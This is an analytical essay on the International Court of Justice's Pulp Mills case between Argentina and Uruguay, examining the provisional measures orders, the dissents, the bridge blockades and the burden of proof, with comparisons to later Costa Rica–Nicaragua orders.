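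Hatfield Consultants listed many gaps. The companies had not described their designs in enough detail to show that they would use the best available techniques throughout. There was no complete list of discharges and apparently no independent check of the companies' estimates. The draft study dismissed dioxins as "undetectable" without saying how sensitive the tests would be, which the experts called "rather cavalier". It had little data on the river, especially on a small bay just downstream of Orion where effluent might accumulate. It also did not clearly explain why the companies had chosen these sites or estimate the value of the tourism that Argentina feared losing.

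But the experts also rejected predictions of catastrophic environmental damage as "unsupported" and "unreasonable", because many similar modern mills had caused no such damage. They thought most of the draft's faults were omissions and that the companies had probably overestimated many of their discharges. They wrote that opponents often assumed the new mills would work like old ones, an understandable mistake when the companies had disclosed so little.

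Sands read out a list of the criticisms and left out these conclusions. He was careful to say that Argentina took no position on whether the report was valid. His caution is understandable, because endorsing the whole report would have meant accepting its finding on catastrophic damage. The Hatfield Report is strong evidence that Argentina lacked the information it needed to judge the mills. The treaty procedure exists to provide that information, so the report supports the treaty argument more than it supports any claim of irreparable harm.

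Uruguay correctly replied that the criticisms did not concern DINAMA's own assessments, but this was not very reassuring. The experts had reviewed the companies' studies as well as the IFC's draft, and the news agency IPS reported that Uruguay's government had accepted the companies' studies. However, DINAMA had sent Botnia seven requests for more information before authorizing Orion, according to an audit by the CAO (2006), the World Bank Group's office for complaints and audits. In the same audit, the CAO criticized the IFC for publishing incomplete environmental assessments in breach of its own disclosure policy. Sands cited the audit as further proof of unanswered questions, but the auditors were checking the IFC's procedures and made no finding that the mills would damage the river.

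Argentina also had evidence of losses from construction itself. Twenty-seven estate agents in Gualeguaychú swore that property sales had almost stopped, and the city's tourism secretary swore that a Spanish company had halted work on a five-star hotel. Uruguay therefore exaggerated when it claimed that Argentina had offered no evidence of such losses. But these witnesses had local interests at stake, and investors were presumably frightened by the prospect of a working mill. Kohen argued that a halt would reassure investors by showing that the location was still undecided. A halt might have helped a little, but a hotel company planning for decades would still have had to wait for the judgment.

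Many of the open questions were close to an answer. On 9 May 2006, five days after Argentina sued, the IFC (2006) published a plan to redo the study, covering dioxins, the spread of effluent in the river, fish, smells and the choice of sites. It expected the work to take 60 to 90 days once it had appointed consultants. The IFC (2006) released the final study on 12 October, three months after the Court's order, and said it was confident that the mills would comply with its environmental policies. In a Botnia press release carried by Cision (2006), Dwernychuk and McCubbin said that the new version "effectively addresses" the issues they had raised.

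Dwernychuk (2006) went further that December in *Pulp mills controversy*, writing that claims of irreparable damage had no basis in scientific fact, provided that the companies ran the mills as designed. Argentina's best expert evidence thus came from a man who disagreed with its central claim. The judges could not know in July how the final study would turn out, but the original report, which they could read, did not predict a catastrophe.

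### Reasonable uncertainty as the test

Vinuesa, in *Dissenting Opinion of Judge ad hoc Vinuesa*, agreed with the majority that Argentina had not proved that authorizing and building the mills had in themselves already caused irreparable harm to the environment. He also agreed that Uruguay bore the risk of losing the case, and even that the mills would not be a fait accompli.

He strongly disagreed that building was a "neutral or innocent step". People build pulp mills to run them, so he refused to consider construction apart from the pollution that might follow. This is compatible with his concession about the fait accompli, because even though a half-built mill does not bind the judges, each month of work commits more money and brings the first discharge closer.

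Vinuesa objected mainly to the majority's standard of proof. The majority looked for evidence that pollution would cause irreparable damage, but he thought Argentina only had to show that the works had created "a reasonable basis of uncertainty" about their probable negative effects, and that it had done so. He also complained, fairly, that the majority had dismissed Argentina's evidence in one sentence without explaining how it had weighed each side's documents.

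He gave two legal grounds for the lower standard. The first was that the precautionary principle is already a binding rule of general international law. He asserted this without examining state practice, and the position was contested in 2006. Alternatively, he argued that Argentina and Uruguay had built precaution into the 1975 Statute by agreeing that CARU would take part in assessing environmental effects. This argument is better because it depends on what the two governments had promised each other. But although a duty to assess a project jointly is a precaution, it does not follow that a court must halt the project whenever the assessment is incomplete. The treaty does not specify what evidence an interim order requires.

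As proof of the uncertainty, Vinuesa cited Uruguay's statement at the hearings that there was not yet a final environmental assessment of the mills' operation. But Uruguay licensed mills in stages, as many governments do. According to the CAO, a first permit allowed specified building works, and Orion's came with 34 conditions, including further plans and studies due at later stages. Under such a system, the regulator always has unfinished work during construction. If an unfinished assessment is enough to justify a halt, a neighbour could stop nearly every large plant, and projects would be easier to stop when a government kept assessing them than when it approved everything at the start.

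Vinuesa could reply that the word "reasonable" excludes trivial doubts. But his test mentions only "negative effects", whereas Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration applies to threats of serious or irreversible damage. Elsewhere in the opinion he writes of uncertainty about a risk of irreparable harm, which is a narrower test and easier to defend. It would let a court ignore doubts about smells or lorry traffic and consider only those about irreparable harm. Argentina's position is weaker under this version, since the Hatfield Report raised many kinds of doubt but found no reason to expect catastrophe. Argentina's best remaining points are the dioxins, which persist for a long time, and the shortage of data on the bay.

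### The Great Belt case used against the majority

The majority had relied on the Great Belt case, but Vinuesa read it as a reason to act. In that 1991 case, the Court found no urgency because Denmark had promised to keep the strait clear until after the expected date of judgment.

Vinuesa applied the same reasoning to Orion. The mill would open in mid-2007, before any judgment, and Uruguay had given no assurance that it would wait for one. He wrote that a "simple and straightforward application" of the Court's own criterion should have led it to find urgency.

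He was right about timing, but the comparison does not establish irreparable prejudice. A low bridge blocks tall rigs as soon as it spans the channel, so the injury alleged in 1991 would have begun with the obstruction. A mill does not necessarily injure a river when it starts operating. Argentina still had to show that the discharges would do lasting damage, and the majority had found no evidence of that. The precedent fits the treaty right much better. If Uruguay had a duty not to build before the ruling, it was breaching that duty every day construction continued, and Argentina could show this without evidence of pollution.

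The 1991 case also suggests that the Court could have taken a milder step and asked Uruguay to promise not to start the mills before judgment. Argentina preferred an early halt, and a finished but idle mill would put everyone under great pressure to let it open.

### A halt until Uruguay followed the procedure

Vinuesa would have accepted less than Argentina had requested. He noted that the Court may order measures that neither side has asked for, and cited nine orders from 1951 to 1993. The majority only took note of Uruguay's promise to comply with the 1975 Statute. Vinuesa would have enforced that promise by suspending construction until Uruguay notified the Court that it had fulfilled its obligations under the treaty's procedure. If Argentina failed to do its part, Uruguay could ask the Court to lift the suspension. He also wanted the Court to encourage a settlement and speed up the proceedings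 on the merits, as it had in 1991.

The objection that uncertainty would stop every project mostly does not apply to this order. The order would apply only where a treaty requires consultation and there is reason to think that the builder skipped it. It would end once Uruguay had completed a list of known steps, without requiring Uruguay to prove that the mills were harmless, which no builder can do completely. It would not give Argentina a veto, as long as the suspension ended with the procedure whether or not the two governments agreed.

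The argument for an order to stop construction relies on the treaty right to consultation, so uncertainty explains why consultation matters but does not determine when work stops or resumes. A government with the same doubts about a neighbour's factory but no such treaty could not use this argument to obtain an order. Vinuesa might have accepted this limit, since he saw the procedure as the way the two states had agreed to put precaution into practice.

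If the treaty's steps had begun on the day of the order and run their full length of about 390 days, such a halt would have ended in early August 2007, the month Orion was due to open. A halt until the IFC published its final study would have ended after three months, though Vinuesa did not propose one. Either would have cost much less than a suspension until the judgment in April 2010. Even a short halt carried some risk for Uruguay, as ENCE's withdrawal suggests.

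The order would have been difficult to apply because Uruguay maintained that it had already complied with the treaty and might have told the Court so the next day. Argentina would have objected, and the judges would have had to decide what the procedure required and whether Uruguay had followed it, which was much of the case on the merits. A workable order would have named the steps Uruguay had to take, such as giving CARU the full impact studies and allowing Argentina 180 days to respond.

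The other defect is that, to make Uruguay follow the procedure, the judges had to believe, at least provisionally, that it had not done so. This finding was much easier to make than the one Bennouna thought impossible. The treaty may be unclear about building during a lawsuit, but it plainly requires a state to inform CARU of its plans, and Argentina said that Uruguay had never formally done this for either mill. The Court found this breach in 2010, but in 2006 it did not discuss a suspension limited to the time needed for consultation.

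## The 2007 order on the bridge blockades

Four months after the Court refused to stop the mills, Uruguay asked it for protection from a blockade. On 20 November 2006 Argentine protesters closed the road to the bridge at Fray Bentos, which normally carried 91 per cent of Uruguay's exports to Argentina. They wanted Uruguay to give up the Orion mill, and they planned to stay at least three months, through the summer holidays. *Latin American Dispute Goes to World Court* (Mulder, 2006) reports that Argentines made up about 80 per cent of Uruguay's foreign visitors in that season. Uruguay sent troops to guard the mill.

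Mulder wrote that the protesters were responding to the World Bank's decision to help finance Orion, but Bekker dates that vote to 21 November, the day after the blockade began. The protesters may have been trying to influence the vote.

### The Mercosur ruling on earlier blockades

Protesters had closed the same road, with interruptions, from December 2005 until 2 May 2006, and a road to a second bridge for most of that time. Uruguay complained to an arbitral tribunal of Mercosur, the South American trade bloc that includes both countries. Three arbitrators, from Spain, Uruguay and Argentina, ruled unanimously on 6 September 2006 (Mercosur, 2006).

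Argentina told the arbitrators that the protesters were exercising their rights of expression and assembly, which, unlike trade rules, have constitutional rank in Argentina. It also said that trade and tourism had grown during the blockades. The arbitrators sympathized with the residents' alarm and accepted that the Argentine government had acted in good faith and had not encouraged the protesters. But they held that the protests had gradually lost their legitimacy because they went on for more than three months of the busiest season with no clear end. They found that Argentina should have taken effective steps against the protests, and that its lack of due diligence was incompatible with its commitment to the free movement of goods and services.

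Argentina probably could have done more to stop the blockades. Uruguay pointed out that the Argentine authorities had stopped an attempt to block a third crossing in February 2006. According to a University of British Columbia summary of the case, the protesters left in May, two weeks after Argentina's president asked them to.

The ruling gave Uruguay little in practice. The arbitrators refused to order Argentina to prevent future blockades because they thought this would amount to making law for one member of the bloc. They expected clear rules to be enough to prevent more blockades, but the protesters returned eleven weeks later. The arbitrators also held that Mercosur's rules do not oblige a state to pay for the damage its breach has caused.

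### The two governments change places

On 29 November Uruguay asked the Court to order Argentina to take all reasonable steps to end the blockades, to do nothing that might aggravate the dispute, and to do nothing else that might prejudice Uruguay's rights in the case. It offered to withdraw the request if Argentina promised to keep the roads open.

At the hearings on 18 and 19 December, Argentina argued that the Court had no power to consider the request, because the case was about the 1975 Statute, which does not regulate road traffic, and Uruguay had already taken its complaint about traffic to Mercosur. Uruguay accepted that the Court could not rule on whether the blockades were lawful, but said they threatened two rights that were before the Court: its right to build and run the mill until judgment, and its right to have the dispute settled by the Court rather than by Argentine pressure.

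Uruguay then had to show irreparable prejudice. It argued that if the economic pressure forced it to halt Orion, the whole project would be lost, and no judgment could restore it. The protesters and the Argentine government shared a goal, and Uruguay claimed that this was why Argentina had decided "at the highest level" not to act against them.

Uruguay asked the Court to judge urgency by when the harmful activity would happen, "not necessarily the harm itself". On this view, the request was urgent because the blockades were already under way, even if they would not affect the mill for some time. Uruguay had argued the opposite in June, when its new argument would have helped Argentina considerably because construction was also under way. The Great Belt case gave Uruguay little support, because a bridge obstructs ships at once, whereas a blockade would harm Uruguay's right to build only if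 Uruguay or Botnia gave in.

Argentina changed its position just as much. In June it had said that a reasonable risk was enough, but now it objected that Uruguay had no evidence of any effect on the building work. It argued that Orion was 70 per cent complete and that any damage from an interruption would be "perfectly 'reparable'". It also said that Uruguay could lose its right to a judgment only if the case were discontinued, which nobody had proposed. Marcelo Kohen added that Botnia kept saying the mill would be ready by the end of 2007. He took this as proof that the blockades were not strangling Uruguay's economy, though it proved only that they were not delaying Botnia.

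Argentina's account of the blockades was less convincing. It called them "sporadic, partial and geographically localized", yet Mulder quotes its agent, Susana Ruiz Cerutti, as saying that one bridge was permanently blocked. Argentina also cited growth in trade and tourism over the first three quarters of 2006, before the new blockade started.

### Why the Court refused

The International Court of Justice agreed with Uruguay that it could consider the request. In paragraph 29 of its order, it held that "any right Uruguay may have" to continue building the mill and start it up before judgment was a claimed right in the case, which provisional measures could in principle protect. The same was true of Uruguay's right to have the Court decide the dispute. The Court explained that the rights of the state being sued do not depend only on how the other side has framed its claim.

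The Court considered whether Uruguay's claimed right to build was in danger but, as in July, did not decide whether the right at issue existed.

The Court found that construction had "progressed significantly" since the summer despite the blockades, that Uruguay had granted two further authorizations, and that work was continuing. It was therefore not convinced that the blockades risked irreparable prejudice to Uruguay's rights under the 1975 Statute. Even if there was such a risk, Uruguay had not shown that it was imminent. The Court expressly did not consider whether the blockades had damaged Uruguay's economy.

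The Court's reading of the facts on the right to build was sensible. Botnia had spent heavily on a mill that was more than two-thirds finished and had just secured World Bank support, so it was unlikely to abandon the project because of a closed road. But the reasoning puts a threatened state in an awkward position. By refusing to give in, Uruguay supplied the evidence that it needed no protection. If it had suspended the work, it would have had a stronger case but might have lost the mill.

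The order's reasoning is weaker on Uruguay's right to have the Court settle the dispute. The Court accepted that it could protect this right, but its reasons dealt only with the progress of construction, and a state can keep building while still under pressure to give up its case.

### Orders not to aggravate a dispute

Uruguay argued that the Court could at least order Argentina not to aggravate the dispute, even without a threat of irreparable damage. The Court had often given such orders. Its predecessor first did so in 1939, in a case between Belgium and Bulgaria about an electricity company. In 1986 a chamber of the Court, dealing with armed clashes between Burkina Faso and Mali, said that it could act against aggravation "independently" of the parties' requests.

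Palchetti (2008), in *The Power of the International Court of Justice to Indicate Provisional Measures*, explains that that word has two possible meanings. The chamber may have meant only that judges can order a measure that nobody has requested. Or it may have meant that preventing aggravation is enough to justify an order, even without a finding of irreparable harm.

In 2007 the Court adopted the narrower view, that it could order states not to aggravate a dispute only if it also ordered other measures. It noted that it had always done both together in the past. Since it had refused Uruguay's main request, it also refused the request for a non-aggravation order, and it rejected the third request for the same reasons. Palchetti, who discloses that he advised Uruguay in the case, calls this the Court's first explicit ruling on the point. He considers it consistent with the Court's earlier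 practice, but thinks neither that practice nor Article 41 required it.

*Declaration of Judge Buergenthal* (2007) supports the refusal but sets out an opposing view of the Court's powers. Buergenthal argued that the Court can protect the rights in dispute from irreparable harm and, separately, can stop a party from using coercion outside the courtroom to undermine the proceedings. He was right that the Court's practice of always using the two powers together did not prove that it lacked the power to use the second alone. Article 41 lets the Court act when "circumstances so require", which leaves room for his reading, although the same sentence says that the measures must preserve the parties' rights.

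Buergenthal proposed a different test for the second power, based on whether the coercion seriously harmed a state's ability to protect its rights in the proceedings. Uruguay failed this test too, because it could still defend itself in The Hague despite the considerable economic harm the blockades had done. The test would therefore cover very few cases, since a government under severe economic pressure can usually still litigate. Earlier in the declaration, he described the power more broadly, as covering coercion that is "calculated to undermine" the administration of justice. If purpose were enough, Uruguay would have had a better case, since the protesters openly wanted to force a result that the Court had refused to order. But it would still have had to link that purpose to the Argentine government, and the Mercosur arbitrators had found no sign that the government encouraged the earlier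 blockades.

Palchetti conjectures that the Court became more cautious about ordering parties not to aggravate a dispute because it had held in LaGrand that provisional measures are binding. When such an order is binding but vague, it can start a new dispute about what counts as aggravation. If the Court had addressed one to both governments in this case, Argentina could have claimed that every new permit for Orion violated it, and so tried to obtain the halt that the Court had refused in July 2006.

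The Court instead repeated its July appeal to both governments to avoid anything that might make the dispute harder to resolve. Uruguay had called that appeal an "injunction" and accused Argentina of breaking it. But the appeal appears only in the Court's reasons, and Palchetti and Bekker both explain that it is not binding. *Declaration of Judge Koroma* (2007) defended repeating it on the ground that judges should encourage states to settle their disputes peacefully as well as decide them. The protesters had closed the bridge four months after the first appeal, so there was little reason to expect a second to have much effect.

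### A toll on building

In *Dissenting opinion of Judge ad hoc Torres Bernárdez* (2007), Uruguay's judge ad hoc argued that the protesters were charging Uruguay a "toll", since it had to either stop building or lose trade and tourism. The majority took the continuing work as a sign that Uruguay's right was safe. He rejected this reasoning because the toll grew every day and nothing in the 1975 Statute or the Court's procedure required Uruguay to pay it.

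Money can normally compensate for lost trade, so he still needed to show irreparable harm. He found it in the chance that Botnia would leave, since a judgment could not bring the mill back to Fray Bentos. He conceded that Botnia had no such plans at the time, but said that the Court should look for a risk of harm, not the harm itself. ENCE had, after all, already moved its mill to another site. He would have ordered Argentina to end the blockades and both governments not to aggravate the dispute.

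The toll is a good description of what was happening to Uruguay, but it does not make Botnia's departure likely. ENCE had left at a much earlier stage of the work. His case for an order is stronger when based on Argentina's duties. A state must not allow people to use its territory to violate another state's rights, and a state that has taken a dispute to court should not let its citizens force the result it wants before the court rules. However, he had left the question of whether Argentina had acted unlawfully to the merits stage.

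His approach resembles that of Judge ad hoc Vinuesa, who in July had wanted the Court to act on reasonable uncertainty. Vinuesa voted against Uruguay in January without writing an opinion, so he did not explain why Uruguay should have to prove more than Argentina.

### Equal treatment and its limits

The other judges were more consistent, holding both governments to the same test and leaving each free to return with new facts. Six months after the July order, the Court refused Uruguay's request as well, which rebuts the suspicion that the earlier decision simply favoured industry over the environment.

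But the same test left Uruguay more exposed than Argentina. In July the Court had warned Uruguay that it would bear the risk of losing the case. It gave Argentina no such warning about losses from the blockades, and it had little basis for one, since the 1975 Statute does not cover road traffic. The Mercosur arbitrators had already said that their rules did not require compensation. Uruguay therefore had no obvious way to recover its losses even if it won the case over the mill. Those losses were irreparable in the ordinary sense, but the Court's test covers only harm to the rights in dispute.

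After the court refused both requests, Botnia kept building and the protesters kept the road closed. Argentina's foreign minister, Jorge Taiana, welcomed the January order as the end of a "smoke screen" and invited Uruguay to talks, according to MercoPress' *Pull mills dispute* (2007). King Juan Carlos of Spain was already trying to bring the two governments together. The governments had not reached an agreement when the mill started up that November. About three weeks later, with protesters threatening larger blockades, Uruguay itself closed three bridges and kept the one at Fray Bentos shut, according to AS/COA's *Blocked Bridges between Neighbors*.

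The blockade was still in place in June 2010, two months after the final judgment, when Argentina's justice minister said the government would carry out an Argentine judge's order to clear the road, though without "repression" (MercoPress, 2010). By then the two presidents had agreed that scientists from both countries would monitor the river. Uruguay had offered joint monitoring four years earlier, at the first hearings. On 16 June the protesters' assembly voted 402 to 315 to lift the blockade for 60 days, and traffic crossed the bridge again three days later (Americas Program, 2010).

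## What must be proved before a project is stopped

Supporters and critics of the 2006 refusal agree that a court should be able to stop a factory that is about to ruin a shared river. They first disagree about how much evidence of danger should be required and which government should have to supply it.

To decide whether to stop a project, a court must settle three questions that people often merge: how likely the harm must be, how firmly the evidence must establish that likelihood (the standard of proof), and who loses if the evidence leaves the judges unsure (the burden of proof).

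Suppose a court will stop a factory if there is at least a 10 per cent chance that it will destroy a fishery before judgment. One team of experts puts the chance at 15 per cent, and another puts it at 1 per cent. If the judges are 60 per cent confident that the higher estimate is right, the objecting state wins under a standard of "more likely than not" but loses if the court demands 80 per cent confidence. If the judges cannot choose between the estimates, the side that bears the burden of proof loses.

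A call for precaution could mean lowering the required likelihood of harm, lowering the standard of proof, or shifting the burden of proof, with very different results. A court that acts on a 1 per cent chance of disaster still needs evidence of that chance, while a court that makes the builder prove safety can stop a project about which nobody has any evidence. Judge ad hoc Vinuesa's "reasonable basis of uncertainty" lowered both the required likelihood and the standard of proof, though he still expected Argentina to show that the uncertainty existed. The majority in 2006 did not specify either the likelihood or the standard it required, and decided mainly on the ground that Argentina bore the burden of proof and had not supplied the evidence.

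### The burden of proof in the 2010 judgment

At the merits stage, Argentina argued that the 1975 Statute took a precautionary approach, so Uruguay had to prove that the Orion mill would not cause significant damage. It also argued that the treaty gave each government an equal duty to persuade the judges, Uruguay that the mill was harmless and Argentina that it was harmful. Uruguay replied that the state bringing a case must prove it unless a treaty expressly provides otherwise. It added that Argentina's case was so weak that Uruguay would win whichever side bore the burden of proof.

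The International Court of Justice agreed with Uruguay that whichever government asserts a fact must establish it (paragraphs 162 to 164 of the judgment). The court found that a precautionary approach "may be relevant in the interpretation and application" of the treaty but does not reverse the burden of proof, and that nothing in the treaty divided the burden equally between the two governments.

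The Court rejected only one version of precaution, the one that makes the builder prove safety. It did not say whether precaution might lower either the likelihood of harm a state must show or the confidence judges need in the evidence. It also did not name a standard of proof. It found that some of Argentina's claims lacked "clear" evidence and that others had not been established "to the satisfaction of the Court", but a government planning its next case could not tell from these phrases how much evidence would have been enough.

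The Court had a good reason to leave the burden of proof on the objecting state, since no builder can prove that a mill will never do damage. The more serious objection is that the builder holds the designs and discharge estimates, so an objecting state can lose for lack of evidence it had no way to get. The Court partly addressed this in paragraph 163, saying that the state being sued should co-operate by providing evidence in its possession, but it attached no penalty for failing to do so. A firmer rule would let judges presume against the builder on any fact it could easily have documented but did not. The objector would still bear the general burden of proof, but the builder would not gain by withholding evidence.

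### The duty to assess the impact

Paragraph 204 of the judgment is more helpful to objecting states. In it, the International Court of Justice held that general international law may now require an environmental impact assessment when a planned industrial activity risks significant harm across a border, particularly to a shared resource. The state must carry out the assessment before the project goes ahead and then monitor the effects throughout the project.

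The duty to assess a project's environmental impact arises when there is a risk of harm, so the state planning the project has to start producing evidence long before anyone could prove damage. The objecting state still bears the burden of proof, but it should at least have a study to work from.

Neither the 1975 Statute nor general international law specifies what an environmental impact study must contain, so the Court left each state to decide for itself, taking account of the project's size and likely effects. Argentina complained that Uruguay had not considered other sites for Orion. The Court pointed to the International Finance Corporation's final study, which showed that Botnia had evaluated four sites in 2003. Botnia had ruled out La Paloma because it had little fresh water and was important for birds, Nueva Palmira because it was close to homes and recreation areas, and Paso de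 los Toros partly because the river ran too low there in the dry season. The Court also found that none of the instruments Argentina cited obliged Uruguay to consult the people likely to be affected, though Uruguay had consulted them.

Under these rules, a government that wants to approve a project can meet its duty with a cursory study. The neighbouring state must then prove that the study was inadequate, which again requires expert knowledge of the plant.

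### Judges without experts

Judges Al-Khasawneh and Simma agreed that Uruguay had breached its procedural obligations but voted against the finding that it had met its substantive ones (*Joint Dissenting Opinion of Judges Al-Khasawneh and Simma*, 2010). They did not conclude that the mill had polluted the river, but they thought the Court had handled the science so badly that its findings had no sound basis and they could not endorse a conclusion either way.

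Argentina and Uruguay disagreed about how water moves at Fray Bentos, which affects how quickly the river dilutes effluent. Argentina built a three-dimensional model and used sonar to record the current at a range of depths for about a year. Botnia had relied on a two-dimensional model. The International Court of Justice saw "no need" to examine in detail which model was sounder. It reasoned that CARU, the joint river commission, must have allowed for the river's capacity when it set its water quality standards, so Argentina had to show that the mill's discharges violated those standards.

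This neatly avoided the argument about models, and neither government had claimed that the standards ignored the shape and flow of the river. But it relied on an assumption about CARU's work that the judges did not test. Al-Khasawneh and Simma argued that no ordinary court can tell without expert help whether a two-dimensional model is good enough. They thought the Court had made Argentina prove claims that the Court itself could not fully understand. Judges who cannot tell which team of experts is more reliable will tend to treat the evidence as evenly balanced, and the objector, who bears the burden of proof, will then lose cases that better-informed judges might have decided on the facts.

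The Court used neither of the two ways it had to get expert help. Its rules allow it to have the governments bring their experts to be questioned by both sides and the judges. Article 50 of its Statute allows it to appoint experts "at any time", and both governments may then comment on the report. Some of the scientists instead addressed the judges as members of the legal teams, which protected them from cross-examination. The Court itself said it would have found them more useful as expert witnesses.

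Judges Al-Khasawneh and Simma pointed out that the Court had appointed experts before. In 1948, in Britain's case against Albania over mines in the Corfu Channel, it asked three naval experts to report on visibility off the Albanian coast, because Britain said that Albania could have seen the mines being laid. Panels at the World Trade Organization usually appoint three to six experts, who answer in writing and then explain their answers at a meeting with both sides. The two judges also criticized the Court's habit of consulting specialists privately. Robert Jennings, a former president of the Court, had written that the Court quite often employed map-makers, hydrographers and others without telling the governments involved.

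Some who accepted the result shared the complaint. Yusuf, in *Declaration of Judge Yusuf*, voted with the majority but thought a Court-commissioned report would have given both governments more confidence in the Court's technical findings. McDermott, in *International Environmental Disputes and the Need for Court-Commissioned Independent Experts*, wanted the Court to investigate long-term effects itself before reaching legal conclusions.

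The criticism is persuasive, partly because it favours neither side. Independent experts might have confirmed everything Uruguay said. They cannot remove all doubt, especially about a plant that has not yet opened, but they can reduce the number of cases decided by the burden of proof. They would have been hard to use in the ten weeks between Argentina's request and the Court's order. But Article 50 sets no deadline, and the IFC planned, finished and published its own revised study in only about five months. If the Court had appointed experts in July 2006, they could have reported well before Orion started up in November 2007, in time for Argentina to make a second request.

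The dissenters, Al-Khasawneh and Simma, also argued that the Court should have looked forward as well as back. They read Article 12 of the 1975 Statute, which sends unresolved disagreements to the Court, as asking the judges to assess a project's risks before it is built and to try to prevent harm instead of waiting to compensate for it. The majority saw no practical difference between a referral under Article 12 and an ordinary lawsuit. By 2010 the mill had been running for more than two years, so it was natural to ask whether it had done any damage, but that is a different question from whether Uruguay had taken a reasonable risk when it authorized the mill in 2005.

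They also thought the Court should have taken Uruguay's failure to follow the treaty's procedure into account when deciding whether Uruguay had protected the river. A skipped consultation is weak evidence of pollution, but it is a much better reason to deny the builder the benefit of any doubt that the consultation would have cleared up.

### Plausible rights and possible harm

The passages from the 2010 judgment concern what a state must prove by the end of a case. A state asking for provisional measures has had no time to gather that kind of evidence, and the Court has set somewhat different requirements in its later orders.

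The plausibility condition comes from *Belgium v. Senegal* (2009), a dispute over Senegal's duty to prosecute or extradite the former president of Chad. *Declaration of Judge Greenwood* explained the test two years later. A state must offer "something more than assertion but less than proof", enough to show a reasonable possibility that the right exists and applies to its case. Greenwood agreed with what Judge Abraham had written in 2006, and thought the Court had only spelled out what its power already implied.

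Plausibility in this sense is a test of the right, and a state can pass it without showing that anything is in danger. Greenwood treated danger as a separate question, on which a state must show only that irreparable prejudice might occur, not that it will. He reasoned that the Court cannot ask for the detailed evidence it expects at the merits stage, because it hears these requests urgently and without written pleadings.

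The Court requires a "real and imminent risk" of irreparable prejudice occurring before its final decision. In 2011 it referred to a risk that such prejudice "may" be caused, but by the end of 2013 it had replaced "may" with "will" without explanation. Under either wording, a risk can be real even when the harm is far from probable. The Court has not said how likely the harm must be, but a series of requests by Costa Rica and Nicaragua, which also share a river, makes its practice easier to understand.

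### The wetland and the dredgers

The San Juan River belongs to Nicaragua, but Costa Rica owns the right bank for part of its length. In late 2010 Costa Rica accused Nicaragua of sending troops into about 3 square kilometres of wetland at the river's mouth, felling trees and cutting a channel, or *caño*, through to a lagoon. Nicaragua said the land was its own. Costa Rica asked the Court to keep Nicaraguans out of the area, to forbid further digging and felling, and to suspend a wider dredging programme in the river.

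In its 2011 order in *Certain Activities Carried Out by Nicaragua in the Border Area*, the International Court of Justice gave Costa Rica part of what it wanted. The Court found Costa Rica's claim to the land plausible, but did not forbid digging or felling because Nicaragua had said that its work on the channel was over. Nicaragua still planned to send inspectors occasionally, and the Court thought that this endangered Costa Rica's claimed sovereignty and could lead to deadly clashes. It ordered both governments to keep their personnel out, except that Costa Rica could send civilian conservation staff where necessary to prevent irreparable damage to the wetland.

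Environmental lawyers can fairly count this as a measure to protect a wetland, but the Court banned personnel because of the competing claims to the land and the danger of violence, not because of ecological risk. The Court rejected Costa Rica's request about the dredging, which relied mainly on environmental harm. It found that the evidence did not show a risk of irreparable damage to Costa Rica's environment or to the flow of its Colorado River, or that any such risk was imminent.

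The Court did not explain in its order why the dredging evidence fell short. Greenwood thought it should have, and gave his own reasons. A mission from the secretariat of the Ramsar Convention, the treaty on wetlands, had reported on the disputed area. Nicaragua produced experts who disagreed, but the mission's report persuaded him that irreparable damage to the wetland might occur, which was enough at this stage. On the dredging, Nicaragua had told the Court that it would limit the size and type of its dredgers and the amount of sediment they moved, and would reduce the flow of the Colorado by no more than 5 per cent. Costa Rica had no evidence strong enough to contradict this. Greenwood wrote that Costa Rica could return to the Court if Nicaragua dredged more heavily.

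In his view, an independent report was enough to show possible harm even though other experts disputed it. This test is easier for an applicant to meet than the one the Court applied in 2006, but Argentina might still have failed it. The Hatfield Report was also independent, and its experts had called predictions of catastrophe unreasonable.

### The trench on the beach

Costa Rica later returned to the Court over new digging in the wetland. In July 2013 the Court refused requests from both governments to change its earlier order. Four months later it granted new measures because it now had a set of pictures as evidence.

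Satellite images showed no channels in the northern part of the disputed land on 30 June 2013, but two on 5 September. A photograph taken on 18 September showed a shallow trench running from the eastern channel towards the Caribbean. By 5 October the trench crossed the beach, and only a strip of sand, seven metres wide according to Costa Rica, separated it from the sea. A team under Edén Pastora, whom Nicaragua's president had appointed to run a dredging project, dug the channels and the trench.

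In *Certain Activities Carried Out by Nicaragua in the Border Area* (2013), Costa Rica told the International Court of Justice that the river could break through a trench Nicaragua had dug and take a new course, and that engineers might never be able to move it back. Costa Rica's own two expert reports, based on images from September, had concluded that this could happen only if the digging continued. Nicaragua relied on that conclusion because its president had ordered all work to stop on 21 September. But given the trench's length and position by 5 October, the Court thought that rain and river water could change the river's course without any more digging.

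The Court found the risk imminent because the rainy season was swelling the river, a few people with simple equipment could complete the trench, Nicaraguan soldiers were camped metres away, and Nicaragua had not ruled out that digging equipment remained in the area. Nicaragua promised to let nobody connect the channels to the sea, but this did not reassure the Court, because people under Nicaragua's jurisdiction had already dug two channels in disregard of the 2011 order. According to a press release from the Court, Nicaragua had to stop all dredging and other activity in the disputed territory, and to fill the trench within two weeks.

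Costa Rica had dated images of a physical change, a simple account of how that change could move a river, and an opponent whose last assurance had failed. It did not have to prove that the river would probably move. The order was also easy to obey, since Nicaragua had said it could fill the trench in a few days. The Court did not give this as a reason, but it makes the order much easier to defend than suspending a billion-dollar mill would have been on the same evidence.

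The episode also gives some support to the Court's suggestion in 2006 that Argentina could return with new facts. Returning with new facts works well when satellite photographs can show the danger growing, but a chemical building up in the mud of a bay is harder to detect because someone has to be taking samples.

### The road beside the river

Three weeks later the Court refused a request from Nicaragua. Costa Rica was building a 160-kilometre road near the border, and soil from the works was washing into the San Juan River. Nicaragua had asked for the road's environmental impact study and technical reports, emergency measures against erosion, and a ban on further construction until judgment.

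In its 2013 order in *Construction of a Road in Costa Rica along the San Juan River*, the International Court of Justice accepted that the rights Nicaragua claimed were plausible, including a right to receive an impact assessment, for which it quoted its own ruling in the pulp mill case. The request failed because Nicaragua did not prove sufficient danger to those rights. Nicaragua's expert, Mathias Kondolf, estimated that the road delivered between 87,000 and 109,000 cubic metres of sediment to the river each year. Costa Rica's expert, Colin Thorne, replied that even on Kondolf's figures this was only 1 to 2 per cent of the river's total sediment, and 2 to 3 per cent in its lower reaches. Nicaragua did not dispute those percentages. Its photographs of landslides did not show how much sediment had reached the water, and it did not identify precisely which species were at risk.

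The Court unanimously rejected Nicaragua's request for provisional measures over Costa Rica's road. Nicaragua's sediment total, like Argentina's figure for 40 years of effluent, was a poor guide to damage. The judges needed to know how much the road added to the sediment already in the river.

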